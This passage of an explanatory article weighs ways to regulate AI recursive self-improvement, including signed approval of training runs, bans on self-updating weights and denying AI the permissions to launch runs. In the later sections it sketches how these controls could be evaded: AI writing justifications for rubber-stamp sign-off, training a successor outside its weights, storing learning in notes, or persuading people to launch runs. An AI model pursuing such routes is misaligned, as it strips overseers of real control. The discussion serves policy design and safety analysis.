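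The company had already passed one obvious milestone, the point at which its agents worked as many hours in total as its research staff. Before June 2026, the agents worked fewer hours than the staff. By mid-August, they worked 3.1 days for every day of human work. Working time is a poor measure of what each contributes, but this example shows that a company can pass a round number without any obvious change in how research works.

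People at OpenAI still set research priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system. More than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully in the six months to July needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI said in September that it had achieved an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to Fortune (2026), this system could set its own research questions.

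People could also gradually hand over the job of choosing the question to AI, so drawing the line there may not work any better. A researcher might first ask AI for ideas, then choose from its list of ten, and later approve whichever one it recommended.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, would draw the line at AI improving itself in a closed loop without people. He considers this a more practical target for regulation than compute or superintelligence. He thinks automating individual tasks won't cause a sudden change, because people will still do the loosely defined work between them. He notes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need engineers and release products only moderately faster. He also quotes OpenAI's statement that "fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today". That gives governments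 a chance to forbid the closed loop before anyone depends on it.

The main objection is that AI research could become dangerously fast while people are still involved in it. Reason reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A ban on the closed loop would have allowed all of this acceleration, most of which METR attributed to the use of AI in research.

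The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would put the line much earlier. Its first precursor trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. The bill mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. In November, Casar called for a narrower "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, but when an interviewer asked how that would work, he pointed to the broader bill.

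A limit on the speed of progress would be more precise but slow to apply. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, includes a critical threshold for AI that produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. If confirming this took three months, the developer would have made 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace before anyone could confirm the breach.

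A rival government would also need access to private records, because OpenAI's task estimates come from its own logs, which an AI system classifies. The September analysis left out cases with uncertain outcomes. Under a limit, both sides would give up faster progress in every field that uses AI, and possibly some safety research, since OpenAI hopes an automated researcher could help solve alignment. But the company admits it does not know how to reach full self-improvement safely, so developers have some reason of their own to stop short of it.

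### Sharper wordings

Governments could forbid any large training run that a named person had not approved. An inspector could then check for a signed decision without estimating how much of the research AI had done. The rule would still need a number to define "large". A company does so few of the biggest runs that people could review each one properly, but if the rule covered every small experiment, approval could become a formality, as it can when officers check AI-chosen targets in seconds.

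The easiest way around this rule would be to have AI design the run, recommend it and write the justification, and have a person just sign it off. Participants at The Future Society's meeting expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial oversight was enough. One approval might also cover a long series of runs in which each model designed the next. To prevent this, the rule could require a new decision for every successor model and have inspectors from both countries countersign, as Scher and colleagues propose for medium-sized runs.

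Another option, which participants discussed in London, is to ban AI systems from updating their own weights while they run. Inspectors could record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and check later whether it had changed. But a system could comply and still train a separate successor, or store what it learned in notes outside its weights. The ban would also affect ordinary software, such as recommendation systems that learn continuously from what people click.

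Governments could instead forbid AI systems from holding the passwords and permissions needed to start a training run. AI agents could still monitor runs, as they do now, but only a person could launch one. Participants in London warned that a capable model might persuade or instruct people to do what it could not do itself. A government that wanted to evade the rule could also employ someone just to launch the runs.

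A rule that covered only the most advanced models could shift automated research to slightly weaker ones. OpenAI saw a similar effect in August 2026, when it restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the training work it analysed, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85 per cent of the drop.

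The temptation to skip human decisions would also grow as AI research became faster. Suppose a new generation of models takes 24 weeks of work by AI and two weeks of human review. Skipping the review would speed up progress by only about 8 per cent. If AI later did its work in two weeks, skipping the review would double the speed. Governments would therefore find the rule easiest to accept before AI did most of the research. They could reduce the later temptation by setting a minimum time between generations, but they would have to agree on the number of weeks.
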